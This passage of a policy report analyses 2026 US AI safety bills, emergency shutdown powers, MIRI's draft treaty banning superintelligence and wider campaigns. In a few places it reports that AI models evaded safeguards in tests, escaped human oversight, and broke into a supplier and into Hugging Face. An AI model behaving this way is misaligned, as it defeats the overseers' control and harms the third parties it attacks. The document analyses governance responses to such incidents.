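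A coalition including the Future of Life Institute, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and Encode AI then sent the Senate a letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026). As a minimum, the coalition wanted the government to set binding safety standards, require independent audits and let states go further.

### On-site inspectors and the stronger bills

That month, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI proposed on-site inspectors to test the safety of their systems. Responding for the Future of Life Institute in *We must pressure AI companies*, Brakel (2026) called the proposal an excellent first step but wrote that governments "absolutely must not" give the companies a liability shield in return. If passing an inspection protected a company from lawsuits, people harmed by a fault the inspectors missed could go uncompensated.

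Senator Adam Schiff liked the idea of independent monitors inside AI companies. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), he argued that a law should require them at every company, because a voluntary scheme would cover only the companies that agreed to it.

By early December, Congress had three serious proposals. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares a revised FRONTIER Act, Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from three members of the House. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, let the government block dangerous models, and leave stronger state laws in place.

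| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Trahan (Democrat) | Schiff (Democrat) | Jacobs and Beyer (Democrats), Maloy (Republican) |
| Who checks models | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside companies |
| Rules before release | No binding federal safety standards | Government approval required | Models must meet government standards |
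| Limits on the pace of capability growth | No | No | The government could require them |

The MONITOR Act, which Schiff introduced on 3 December, is the clearest licensing proposal. Hashim and colleagues think it would in effect write the Trump administration's existing practice into law. The administration had also acted on audits without Congress, giving leading developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

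The SAFE AI Act is the strongest of the three. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) announced the Act's outline on 19 November. Evaluators would test models before a company used them internally as well as before release, since a dangerous model could escape without being released. Developers would be liable if their models took unintended actions against third parties, as in the break-in at the supplier.

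The groups supported the July FRONTIER Act, but that does not necessarily mean they support these versions. The SAFE AI Act appears to meet all three of the minimum demands the coalition set in September, while the revised FRONTIER Act fails the first because it has no binding federal standards. This comparison is not an endorsement, and the sponsors may have reached similar ideas independently.

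None of the proposals had become law by early December, and little time was left to pass them. Bills that have not passed will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

### Could the government stop a model?

The main provisions of all three bills count as restrictive regulation under the questions about procedure and content. Congress would adopt them in the ordinary way, and they would bind a small number of companies. Three of the powers are closer to exceptional measures than the rest.

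The power to block a release is fairly ordinary. Most people accept that a regulator can keep an unsafe medicine off the market, even when the maker disagrees. An emergency order to halt a model already in use is more drastic, but it also has precedents. In March 2019, after two crashes, the US Federal Aviation Administration grounded the Boeing 737 MAX by emergency order without a vote in Congress.

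A power to halt AI models would be worrying if officials could use it for any reason and for as long as they liked. The Bureau of AI criticises the current proposals for not defining what evidence would justify an emergency shutdown. The SAFE AI Act's timing makes this problem worse. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most other measures would take effect only after 18 months. Until then, the government could stop a model before it had the standards and evaluators needed to judge one. A published test for using the power, an expiry date and quick court review would keep it within ordinary political limits.

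Leaving the power out of the law would not necessarily prevent emergency action. In support of another bill, Rep. Ted Lieu's office said the Commerce Department had already "awkwardly" used an export law to shut down two Anthropic models with advanced hacking abilities. A law written for dangerous models could set clearer limits.

Lieu's bill would require developers to include a way to shut down their systems. His office cited a poll by the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, in which 86% of voters supported such a requirement. This suggests that most people would accept the safeguard, but it does not show that they would trust the government to decide when to use it.

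American regulators routinely keep inspectors at nuclear power stations and examiners inside the largest banks. Placing government evaluators inside AI companies would follow this precedent, though it sounds intrusive. A company could reasonably ask for limits on what the evaluators may copy or disclose.

The evaluators' independence is a bigger concern. The obvious agency for the work is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's small AI testing office. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (November 2026) reported that CAISI had no permanent leader, that it had stopped publishing its research, and that its staff were reporting to the White House. A president could pressure such an office to approve an ally's model or delay a rival's.

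Limits on the pace of capability growth have the fewest precedents. The SAFE AI Act would let CAISI make companies set and obey "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities", or on what they put into development. For example, CAISI might bar a company from more than doubling its training compute in a year. It could also require enough human oversight to rule out fully automated AI research. Emission caps and fishing quotas also restrict an industry's output, but they limit a harm that officials can measure. This rule would limit progress itself, and capabilities are much harder to measure.

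The proposal is still restrictive regulation as drafted, because Congress would grant the power by statute and the limits would apply to a few very large companies. That could change if efficient training methods eventually let individuals build dangerous models on ordinary computers. Enforcing the same limit might then require the government to monitor millions of people, which would be close to the worldwide surveillance Bostrom describes.

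### The case against the rules

Opponents have often argued that regulation would slow useful innovation and help foreign rivals. According to CSIS, the US government opposed state laws on these grounds. The Future of Life Institute, answering questions about the pause letter, replied that the pause would affect only the largest training runs and that six months was too short for others to catch up. The second reply is weaker than it looks, because the institute also admitted that the problems would take more than six months to solve, and a pause that long might let a rival catch up.

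The argument is weaker against the state laws, which do not stop anyone from training a model, and against audits that don't delay a release for long. It applies most directly to limits on capability growth, which are meant to slow development. Supporters of these limits have to argue that the extra safety is worth the delay, and preferably that other countries will accept similar limits.

Rules can also protect large companies from competition, because a small company pays about the same as a large one for an audit. A $2 million audit, for example, would take 0.4% of annual revenue at a company that earned $500 million, but 20% at one that earned $10 million. OpenAI's early support for licensing fits the suspicion that large companies favour rules for this reason, although it later opposed SB 1047. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, argued in 2024 that SB 1047 would hurt universities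 and people who build on openly released models.

Supporters have mostly responded by exempting small developers. The final version of SB 1047 did not cover anyone who spent less than $10 million modifying an existing model, and California and New York reserve their heaviest duties for companies with more than $500 million in revenue. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation praised the July FRONTIER Act for concentrating on the few leading companies and leaving everyone else alone. These exemptions protect newcomers while they are small but do less for a growing competitor, which takes on the full cost of compliance as soon as it crosses the threshold.

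The last common objection is that the harms are speculative. This objection was stronger in 2023, when the pause letter relied mainly on predictions. By September 2026, the coalition could cite incidents from that summer in which models had escaped human oversight and committed cybercrimes. The signatories concluded that advanced AI posed "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks". The incidents are better evidence of catastrophic risk than of existential risk, because breaking into a company shows that a model can evade controls, but not that it could threaten humanity.

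Even a legislator who thinks human extinction is implausible could vote for these laws, for example to prevent a cyberattack on a hospital network. The July text of *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. California's threshold is the same. Shulman and Thornley reserved the word "catastrophe" for at least 5 billion deaths, a hundred million times the 50 in these laws.

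A more practical difficulty is that very good tests still don't exist. The panel that Digital Watch summarised described an "evaluation gap", because existing tests are narrow and quickly become outdated. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a group that promotes private verification, argues that competing verifiers would improve the tests faster than officials could rewrite a fixed rule. That seems plausible if someone holds the verifiers responsible for their mistakes. The Institute for Security and Technology believes that liability for severe harm is what would give the other duties consequences, but found that OpenAI's blueprint stated liability only as a principle and left others to write the working standard.

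## Proposals to ban superintelligence, 2023–2026

The American bills of 2026 would mostly let companies build stronger models as long as they passed the required checks. Some organisations want governments to ban building superintelligence. They think no check could be good enough, because nobody knows how to control a system more capable than people.

### From a six-month pause to a ban

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit, did not sign the pause letter of March 2023. Yudkowsky (2023) wrote in *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, an article for Time, that a six-month moratorium was better than none but that the letter was "asking for too little".

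In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, Eliezer Yudkowsky called for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armed forces. Governments would close the largest computer clusters, track sales of AI chips, and lower the permitted amount of training compute as methods improved. If a country outside the agreement built a large cluster, he wanted the others to be ready to destroy it by airstrike. He also wanted nuclear powers to be "willing to run some risk of nuclear exchange" to prevent large training runs.

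Like Bostrom's 2002 proposal, this one is exceptional in content because it would allow an attack on a country that had attacked nobody. One reader, commenting on the EA Forum's copy of *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, objected that a prominent member of the community was asking governments to commit in advance to preemptive strikes, even against nuclear powers. The reader blamed the naive utilitarian reasoning that Cremer and Kemp had also warned about. Yudkowsky argued in his defence that people deserved an honest account of what stopping AI would take.

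In 2024, ControlAI published *A Narrow Path*, a three-phase plan for legislators. Countries would first pass measures meant to prevent superintelligence for 20 years. They would then build international institutions to keep those measures from collapsing, and finally develop the science needed for powerful AI that humans can control.

ControlAI's *The Direct Institutional Plan* lists what each country could do immediately:

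- ban the deliberate development of superintelligence;
- prohibit dangerous capabilities that might lead to it, such as automated AI research and hacking;
- make companies show that a model will not use a forbidden capability before they run it;
- license advanced AI.

All four are restrictive regulation if a legislature adopts them in the usual way. The second matters most in practice, because officials could hardly recognise superintelligence before somebody had built it, but they can test whether a model can hack. However, a broad ban on hacking would cover systems that already exist in 2026, such as the OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face.

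ControlAI's *2025 AI Action Plan Comments* (2025), addressed to the American government, compared superintelligence to nerve gas and recommended making the US AI safety institute an independent regulator. Like Yudkowsky, ControlAI wanted a ban on superintelligence to cover governments as well as companies.

The demand for a ban reached a much larger public in October 2025, when the Future of Life Institute published its Statement on Superintelligence. Tens of thousands of people signed the statement, which calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and kept under control, and the public strongly supports building it.

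The two conditions would give scientists and the public a say in when the ban ended. Cremer and Kemp had wanted democratic approval of this kind. The statement leaves open who would measure consensus and which countries' publics would count. The scientific condition was far from being met. In a 2023 survey, 38% of respondents who had published at leading AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform humans at every task.

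### How the draft treaty would work

A month after the statement, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI (2025) drafted such a prohibition as a treaty of fifteen articles in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They presented the articles as an illustration and the numbers as best guesses, and accepted that no government was ready to adopt the treaty. In May, Barnett and Scher (2025) had already described, in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a world that first built an "off switch", the ability to monitor and restrict dangerous AI work, and might later use it to halt development.

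One treaty proposal defines superintelligence as an AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. Because a prosecutor could not easily prove that somebody meant to build one, the treaty would presume that intent in anyone who broke its limits without authorisation.

Article IV would ban any training run above 10<sup>24</sup> calculations. A model with 100 billion parameters would reach this limit after training on about 1.7 trillion tokens, by the rule of thumb of six calculations per parameter per token. California's law begins to apply at a threshold 100 times higher. By mid-2025, 50 to 100 models had already exceeded the Article IV limit. People could keep using those models but could not retrain them with more than 10<sup>23</sup> calculations.

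Training runs using between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> floating-point operations would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and either could refuse. Developers would hand over their code and data for review and use only approved methods. Smaller runs would need no permission, and officials could exempt uses such as medicine and self-driving cars from the limits.

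**Chips.** Article V would require countries to move every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s into declared, monitored facilities within 120 days. The H100 is an Nvidia AI chip, and 16 cost about $500,000 in 2025. Each country would also give the treaty body a register of these clusters and update it every 90 days. The owners could keep their chips and use them remotely.

Scher and colleagues chose 16 chips to fit the training limits. Running at half their maximum speed with 8-bit numbers, 16 H100s perform about 1.6 × 10<sup>16</sup> calculations a second. They would take about a week to perform 10<sup>22</sup> calculations and two years to perform 10<sup>24</sup>. Someone with a small undeclared cluster could therefore train a modest model, but training a prohibited one would take impractically long.

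Articles VI and VII would put inspectors in chip factories and data centres. Training a model requires much faster connections between chips than running a finished one, so slow cables could prevent training while still allowing finished models to run. If inspectors could not tell how the owners were using the chips, the owners would have to switch them off.

**Research.** Limits on chips would not be enough if training methods kept improving. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10<sup>24</sup> calculations today would need only 10<sup>22</sup> in a little over four years, and those 16 undeclared chips could train it in a week. Article VIII would therefore ban research that makes general-purpose AI much more capable or greatly reduces the compute needed to train it, and would limit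 work on better AI chips. The ban would cover teaching, funding and publishing as well as experiments.

Article IX suggests that American and Chinese officials could check compliance by interviewing people who have done restricted research, tracking where they work, and placing auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, few enough for governments to track many of them.

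Countries would also use satellites and other intelligence to look for cheating, and would offer asylum to whistleblowers. If there were credible evidence of cheating at a site, its government would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year.

An Executive Council would have to approve each of these inspections by consensus. Its first members would be the United States and China, so either could apparently block an inspection on its own soil. The Security Council veto creates the same problem for the bioweapons treaty. Under the draft, the two governments would also gather their own intelligence, but a suspicion based on satellite images might stay unresolved.

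**Action against violators.** Under Article XII, a member could take "Protective Actions" against any country or group, inside or outside the treaty, if there was credible evidence that the target was trying to build superintelligence. These actions include cyberattacks, chip seizures and military strikes on data centres. The member would normally have to try sanctions and an appeal to the Security Council first, but could skip these steps in an emergency.

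The action would have to be necessary and proportionate. The attacker would publish its reasons and the conditions for stopping, and could not annex territory or try to change the regime. Other members would agree not to retaliate, and the Executive Council would review the action afterwards.

A country could leave after a year's notice, but would have to give up or destroy its large chip clusters. Members could still attack it if it later tried to build superintelligence.

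### Ordinary procedure, drastic content

Governments would negotiate the treaty, and legislatures would debate it and decide whether to ratify it, as they do with other treaties.

The draft's amendment procedure is more unusual. The Executive Council could amend any article, and the amendment would take effect for everyone once the council's own members agreed. As few as two governments could rewrite the obligations of all the others, whereas the Montreal Protocol requires a two-thirds majority to tighten its limits. Countries that never joined would not have agreed to any of the obligations.

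The articles vary in content. Scher and colleagues cite the precedents in the table, but the classification is not theirs.

| Provision | Precedent | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on training compute | The 1974 cap of 150 kilotons on underground nuclear tests | Restrictive regulation |
| Chip register and inspectors | Monitoring of over 700 nuclear facilities | Restrictive regulation |
| No chip sales to non-members | Export controls | Restrictive regulation |
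| Ban on some AI research | American secrecy rules for nuclear weapons data | Restrictive regulation, but close to exceptional |
| Interviewing researchers and tracking their jobs | A programme that employed former Soviet weapons scientists | Exceptional if compulsory and without court supervision |
| Sabotage and strikes | Attacks on nuclear sites in Iran | Exceptional |

People who regard backing a treaty with force as ordinary arms control can argue that states already reserve the right to do so. The Security Council can authorise military action, and governments have attacked weapons programmes without its permission. On this view, Article XII only states what other treaties leave implicit. Scher and colleagues add that writing the threat down makes it more credible, so members are less likely to have to carry it out, and that the treaty can then limit how they use force.

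These are reasonable arguments for including the limits, but the strikes would still be an extraordinary measure. In normal times, most people in a country would reject the bombing of its data centres to stop it from training a model. Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, but many governments condemned the attacks, and the nuclear non-proliferation treaty does not authorise such strikes. The United Nations Charter recognises self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and a training run is not an armed attack. The Security Council also authorises force only after a collective decision, whereas under Article XII one government could act first and explain later. If that government sat on the Executive Council, it could presumably block a finding against itself.

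It is harder to settle whether policing chips and research is also exceptional. Critics can point out that the system would cover the whole world, last for decades and reach into private laboratories. In Hobson and Corry's terms, it would extend security measures to a danger that nobody has yet seen. But the chip rules would directly affect very few people, since hardly anyone owns 16 H100s, and the public already accepts similar controls on nuclear material. Judged by the content question, the chip register is restrictive regulation.

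The research rules are harder to justify. Article VIII would cover much of a large academic field, and officials could redraw the boundary as they learned more, whereas Esvelt's proposed ban on certain virus experiments covered a small, identifiable group of tests. The American nuclear secrecy rules do not settle the matter, because courts never finally decided whether those rules can lawfully apply to ideas that private citizens work out for themselves. Tracking researchers because of what they know resembles the surveillance Esvelt proposed, except that his proposal also involved extremist beliefs.

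Removing Article XII would take away the treaty's clearest exceptional measure. Members could still deny chips to outsiders, since one Taiwanese company makes about 90% of the most advanced logic chips, using machines that only one Dutch company produces. Denying them chips would probably hold back most countries for years. Scher and colleagues keep the article because they think a superintelligence built anywhere could kill everyone, so delaying some countries would not be enough.

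### Verification, power and lost benefits

Scher and colleagues think inspectors could easily find a data centre with 100,000 H100s from its size and electricity use, and probably one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and think clusters of fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find. Yet the treaty would have to account for clusters as small as 17. They propose combining sales records, whistleblowers and police work. A country could also build chips that report their own use, but Scher and colleagues rely on an estimate that a secure version would take two to five years.

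The draft has also become weaker with time. It concentrates on training because, in August 2025, running existing models did not seem likely to speed up AI research much. Scher and colleagues warned that controls would have to become more invasive once that changed. According to the Arms Control Association's *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races*, more than 1,300 AI developers and corporate leaders had signed an appeal, "Pacing the Frontier", by July 2026, warning that they "could be close to automating AI research". If models can do the research, inspectors have to know what each model is working on as well as whether anyone is training a new one.

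A smaller agreement might be easier to start with. FIIA, a Finnish foreign-policy institute, considers mutual risk reduction a pragmatic starting point for the great powers. Scher and colleagues also describe a staged route that starts with hotlines and voluntary disclosures between the United States and China and moves to binding limits only later.

Two governments would control the treaty, and other members could only make suggestions. Hobson and Corry's warning about a "global security elite" applies to this arrangement more than to almost any other proposal in the field. The treaty's inspection system could also help an authoritarian state monitor its scientists.

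Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse the system but think the alternative is worse. They expect that without a treaty, a private company would build superintelligence, perhaps with government help, leaving between one and ten people in control of the most powerful technology ever made. They suggest narrow powers, shared control and transparency as safeguards against government abuse. The comparison is persuasive if superintelligence is close and somebody can control it. If it is far off, people would live with the inspections for decades to avoid a concentration of power that might never happen.

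A ban might delay cures for diseases. It might also delay solutions to other dangers, which is why Bostrom argued in 2002 for speeding up superintelligence. Scher and colleagues reply that people could keep using existing models, and that specialised AI for medicine and science could continue to improve. They admit that the treaty would still sacrifice some benefits and impose costs on industry and financial markets.

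The disagreement over a ban depends on how large the risk is, how many deaths superintelligence would prevent, and what people would learn during the ban. In a rough calculation, a 10% chance of extinction, the figure Scher and colleagues use, means about 800 million expected deaths among people alive now. About 60 million people die each year. If superintelligence would immediately prevent every death, and a ban removed the whole risk, then after about 13 years the ban would have led to more deaths than it prevented. If superintelligence would prevent only a tenth of deaths, that point would come after about 130 years. If the real risk were 1%, both periods would be a tenth as long. If people learned nothing during the ban, they would face the same risk when it ended.

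Scher and colleagues do not fix a length for the ban, because nobody knows how hard it is to make superintelligence safe. One of their suggested conditions for lifting it is that researchers have spent years successfully solving related problems. The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, prefers a definite delay. In its scenario *AI 2040: Plan A*, which the group calls a recommendation and not a prediction, American and Chinese action postpones superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Co-author Daniel Kokotajlo told Axios that a delay would give society more time to prepare (*First look*, 2026).

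### What campaigners asked for in 2026

By August 2026 ControlAI had individually briefed more than 400 legislators in the United States, Britain, Canada and Germany, and over 125 British and 30 Canadian lawmakers supported its campaign, according to the organisation's *Superintelligent AI*. The British supporters included a former minister for AI and Des Browne, who had sat on the Lords committee on extreme risks. Even if all the British supporters sat at Westminster, they would make up less than a tenth of Parliament's roughly 1,400 members.

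Supporting ControlAI's campaign does not always mean supporting a ban. In December 2025, The Guardian described the British campaign as a call to regulate the most powerful systems. The Canadian text in ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* goes further and calls for Canada to negotiate a "trust but verify" regime that would prohibit superintelligence. Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, endorsed ControlAI's work and called for an international agreement that covers superintelligence, but her endorsement does not mention a ban. In September 2026, she and Ahmet Üzümcü, a former head of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, pointed to the world's record of governing nuclear weapons and infectious diseases in *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI*.

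ControlAI also presented a draft bill to the British prime minister's office. In its German text, the campaign calls protection from superintelligence "a national security priority", which is the language of a securitizing move, but it asks legislators for laws and a treaty.

By September 2026 many groups had a more specific target than superintelligence, which was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then do the same. This is easier to write into a rule because it describes work that a company is doing now. Campaigners also fear that it could suddenly make progress too fast for anyone to control.

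On 24 September, during the United Nations General Assembly, three groups published a joint appeal to limit recursive self-improvement "until it can be done safely". AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026) lists 22 organisations that signed within days, including the Future of Life Institute. The signatories objected that companies set and judge their own limits. They asked governments to agree on a common threshold that independent experts could verify, and to create an authority that could enforce safety rules even for models a company uses only internally. They also wanted auditors who could publish their findings freely, and ways to shut systems down in a crisis.

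The appeal built on the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, launched a year earlier, which asked governments to agree on international limits by the end of 2026. Over 300 prominent people and 90 organisations had backed that call.

The Future of Life Institute set out its own demands that day in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026). It wanted every country to license AI both before development and before release, and to halt work on the most dangerous capabilities, "in particular recursive self-improvement". Companies that ignored basic safety requirements would lose access to that country's market, and executives would face criminal liability if their systems caused significant harm. Four days later Brakel also asked for investment in hardware that could verify a future deal between the United States and China.

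The September requests are for restrictive regulations, and none includes force against other countries, though an emergency shutdown power would need the same limits as the one in the American bills. ControlAI's founder, Miotti, continued to press for the full ban. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026), he urged governments to act now "instead of waiting for another warning shot".

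### What the leaders said

The leaders' appeal came out on 21 September, three days before the groups' joint statement. President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway led the appeal, which launched with 22 signatories from 20 countries and the European Commission. Most were heads of state or government, and three were foreign ministers. Later that week, AI Safety Connect counted more than 27 heads of state and government.

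The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) responds to AI systems that had recently evaded safeguards in tests and broken into real computer systems. The leaders wanted AI to remain under human "direction, oversight and control". Their requests are much milder than the campaigners', although the wording sounds similar.

| Subject | Campaign groups | Leaders' call |
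|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence | ControlAI and MIRI want a ban | Not mentioned |
| Recursive self-improvement | Limit or halt it | Not mentioned |
| Testing | Independent auditors choose the tests and publish the results | Mandatory tests before release, with enough access for independent evaluators |
| Enforcement | A regulator with legal powers, criminal liability and exclusion from markets | None specified |
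| International body | Start negotiating now on thresholds and an authority to verify them | "Explore creating" a body that could set standards and help with verification |

Mandatory testing is restrictive regulation once a country writes it into law. Sharing reports of serious incidents and exploring a new institution are routine reforms. The new body would also bring governments together when AI crossed an agreed capability threshold, which resembles the Emergency Platform that many governments had opposed at the United Nations. They might worry less about a measured threshold than they did about the Secretary-General's judgement, if they could agree on how to measure capability.

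The original signatories did not include the leaders of the United States, China, Britain or France. MIRI's treaty depends on the participation of the United States and China, where most frontier development takes place, and the call could not secure this without their leaders. Aguirre reported that, in the same week, President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for "responsible pacing" of AI, which is closer to the campaigners' demand but does not specify a limit.

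Brakel welcomed the leaders' proposal for an institution but wanted them to press companies immediately. Some of the same governments took a further step in Paris on 9 November. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands as the first countries to sign, along with companies including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. The signatories promised a common framework for evaluating advanced models, including for loss of control. They also agreed to publish non-sensitive results and accepted independent evaluation overseen by national authorities.

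The Paris declaration contains no ban and no limit on recursive self-improvement. AI Safety Connect signed it too, less than seven weeks after helping publish the appeal for such a limit.

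## How far the recommendations have moved toward AI

In 2017 the Oxford team that advised Finland's foreign ministry had no AI proposal on its shortlist. By September 2026, more than twenty groups were asking governments to limit self-improving AI. These were mostly different organisations, and the requests that make the news are not always typical, so following the same organisations over time is a fairer way to judge how far recommendations have shifted toward AI.

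### The same organisations at two dates

The Future of Life Institute changed the most. An older description of the institute, which accompanies its podcast, names four risks: AI, biotechnology, nuclear weapons and climate change. In 2026 its website listed the first three as focus areas, but not climate change.

The Future of Life Institute's requests changed more than its list of risks. While governments were negotiating a ban on nuclear weapons in 2017, the institute gave delegates a letter of support from 3,700 scientists in 100 countries, according to its *FLI December 2017 Newsletter* (2017). A year later, its *FLI December 2018 Newsletter* (2018) described a guide for individuals, institutions and governments wanting to divest from nuclear weapons production.

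AI has always been important to the Future of Life Institute. It began funding AI safety research in 2015, and its *2018 Annual Report* (2019) records another $2 million, made possible by Elon Musk, for ten projects on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can.

The policy chapter of the Future of Life Institute's *2024 Annual Report* (2026) covers the European Union's AI Act, California's SB 1047, AI companies' safety practices, autonomous weapons and deepfakes. The report discusses nuclear weapons, climate change and pandemics as dangers in their own right only in another chapter, about a joint letter with The Elders, a group of former world leaders. By mid-2026, about 28 of the 33 projects in the institute's *Our work* concerned AI. Its advice to American policymakers on nuclear, biological and cyber threats came under the heading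 "AI convergence", meaning the ways AI could worsen each threat.

The table compares the institute with three other organisations.

| Organisation | Earlier requests or subjects | Recent requests or subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | 2017–18: a nuclear weapons ban, divestment from nuclear arms, limits on autonomous weapons, AI safety research | 2024–26: binding AI laws, licensing, a ban on superintelligence, a treaty on autonomous weapons |
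| Centre for Long-Term Resilience | 2021: a chief risk officer, biosecurity, AI expertise and regulation | Pandemics and AI; nuclear weapons and climate change listed, but not a current focus |
| Simon Institute | 2023: governance of any hazard that could grow into a global catastrophe | Mostly international AI governance |
| Global Challenges Foundation | 2021: weapons of mass destruction, climate change, ecological collapse, pandemics, asteroids, supervolcanoes, AI | 2026: weapons of mass destruction, climate change, ecological collapse, asteroids, AI in military decisions |

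The Future of Life Institute has changed the subject of its recommendations more than the kind of measure it asks for. In 2017 it supported a treaty banning nuclear weapons, and in 2025 it called for a prohibition on superintelligence. Both would be restrictive regulation if governments adopted them in the ordinary way, so moving from nuclear weapons to AI did not in itself make its requests more drastic.

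Drastic requests are also much older than the concern about AI. *How to save the world*, a 2025 policy handbook by Kinninmont, Miotto and colleagues from the European Leadership Network, says that the philosopher Bertrand Russell was worried about nuclear weapons and wanted the United Nations, or something like it, to gradually become a world government in matters of war and peace.

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience changed much less. *Future Proof*, its 2021 report, already concentrated on biosecurity and AI and left out climate change and nuclear security. The balance between AI and general risk management may have shifted since then, which would not be visible from a list of the hazards covered.

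Even within a single plan, AI's share depends on what one counts. In the version of the British scheme that Toby Ord costed in 2021, the AI unit had 3 of the 24 staff in the departmental units. But AI expertise and the tracking of AI progress made up more than half the cost of the first changes, at £2.19 million of £4.14 million.

The Simon Institute seems to have shifted more sharply toward AI. In 2023 it helped UNDRR produce a report on the traits that the worst hazards share, such as the ability to damage several systems at once and overwhelm the normal emergency response. Since then the institute appears to have worked mostly on how countries can govern AI together. However, UNDRR is a disaster agency, so their joint report would probably have covered many hazards whatever the institute's own priorities were.

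Some of the apparent change may only be in how proposals are labelled. The Federation of American Scientists spent 18 months with the Future of Life Institute bringing together people from government, industry and universities to discuss how AI affects nuclear weapons and other dangers. A proposal to keep AI out of nuclear command could count as either AI policy or nuclear policy. Ord put it under defence in 2021, but an organisation might now put it under AI.

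### Two databases of policy ideas

Recommendations collected from across the field would be better evidence than those of four organisations. Global Catastrophic Risk Policy's *Policy ideas database* (2022) is the closest to such a collection, with 257 ideas from the field's publications sorted by category. The organisation looked for ideas that were specific, feasible and effective.

The database is a limited measure of change. The full version is available only on request, so outsiders cannot easily check what share of the ideas concerns AI. It also began as a snapshot from 2022, and measuring a trend would require a comparable collection from an earlier or later year.

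A separate database covers only AI. Abi Olvera of Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that advises philanthropists and policymakers, collected 443 ideas between mid-2022 and early 2023. She looked mainly for measures the United States could adopt within five to ten years. Her two largest sources were a survey of people working on AI governance and an exchange of ideas with the compilers of the 2022 database. The database rates ideas for expected impact and feasibility on a five-point scale, but has no column for possible harm. The ratings came from an idea's original author, the compilers of the 2022 database or Olvera, and most were quick judgements.

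People in the field had produced hundreds of ideas for AI policy before the pause letter of March 2023 made the subject widely known. Comparing the 443 AI ideas with the 257 ideas on every hazard does not show what share of all recommendations concerned AI, because the first database accepted only AI ideas. Olvera also included many ideas from private documents, and some were near-duplicates that had passed between the two databases. She warned that some of the ideas might have little effect or do harm, and that including an idea did not mean anyone supported it.

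Much of this material was never public. Rethink Priorities' *Submit an Idea to AIPolicyIdeas.com* let contributors choose who could see their ideas. Public ideas could appear on an open website, "semi-public" ones went to approved researchers, and private ones went only to Rethink Priorities' AI policy team and fewer than ten other people. Olvera also asked users not to publicise the details, partly because some information might be dangerous and outsiders might misunderstand the ideas.

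This secrecy has a reasonable defence, since people share half-formed ideas more freely in private and most of those ideas will never become advice. But secrecy prevents outsiders from checking whether the unpublished ideas include exceptional measures. It is also hard to reconcile with Cremer and Kemp's demand for democratic control, because citizens cannot judge proposals they have never seen.

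### What a count of research papers shows

The most systematic measurement of the field is a study of its academic literature, *The state of global catastrophic risk research* (2025). Jehn, Engler and colleagues searched OpenAlex, an open catalogue of academic work, on 3 July 2024 and found 3,437 documents containing "global catastrophic risk" or "existential risk".

They then used bibliographic coupling, which treats two documents as similar if they cite the same works. For example, two papers that cite the same obscure study of crop failure are probably about related subjects. A shared reference to a famous book counts for less, because papers on all kinds of subjects cite it.

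Software grouped the documents into clusters. The researchers read titles and abstracts, discarded clusters that used "existential risk" to mean something else, such as the danger an illness poses to a patient, and kept 1,105 documents for the review. They identified ten clusters:

- four about particular dangers: AI, climate change, pandemics, and emerging biotechnologies;
- three about responses: governance, risk management and mitigation, and global resilience and food security;
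- three about ideas: the field's foundations, reasoning about risk, and transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to overcome their biological limits.

(The division into dangers, responses and ideas is only for convenience here, and some clusters overlap.)

AI was the largest subject, usually making up about a quarter of each year's publications, with climate change a close second. The subjects' shares had stayed fairly stable since about 2010, apart from the appearance of food security in 2015 and a rise in pandemic research in 2020.

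AI can seem to be taking over the field even if its share of the literature stays the same, because the literature grew from around 10 documents a year in 2010 to more than 150 in 2023. If a quarter were about AI in both years, the number of AI documents would have risen from two or three to nearly forty. Someone who followed only AI would have seen about fifteen times as much work.

The governance cluster steadily shrank as a share of the literature. It held an odd mix of papers, most commonly on geoengineering, but also definitions of risk and a proposal for a universal peace treaty. Because the method sorts papers by their references, a paper on regulating AI would probably join the AI cluster. The decline may therefore mean that researchers were writing about the governance of particular dangers instead of governance in general.

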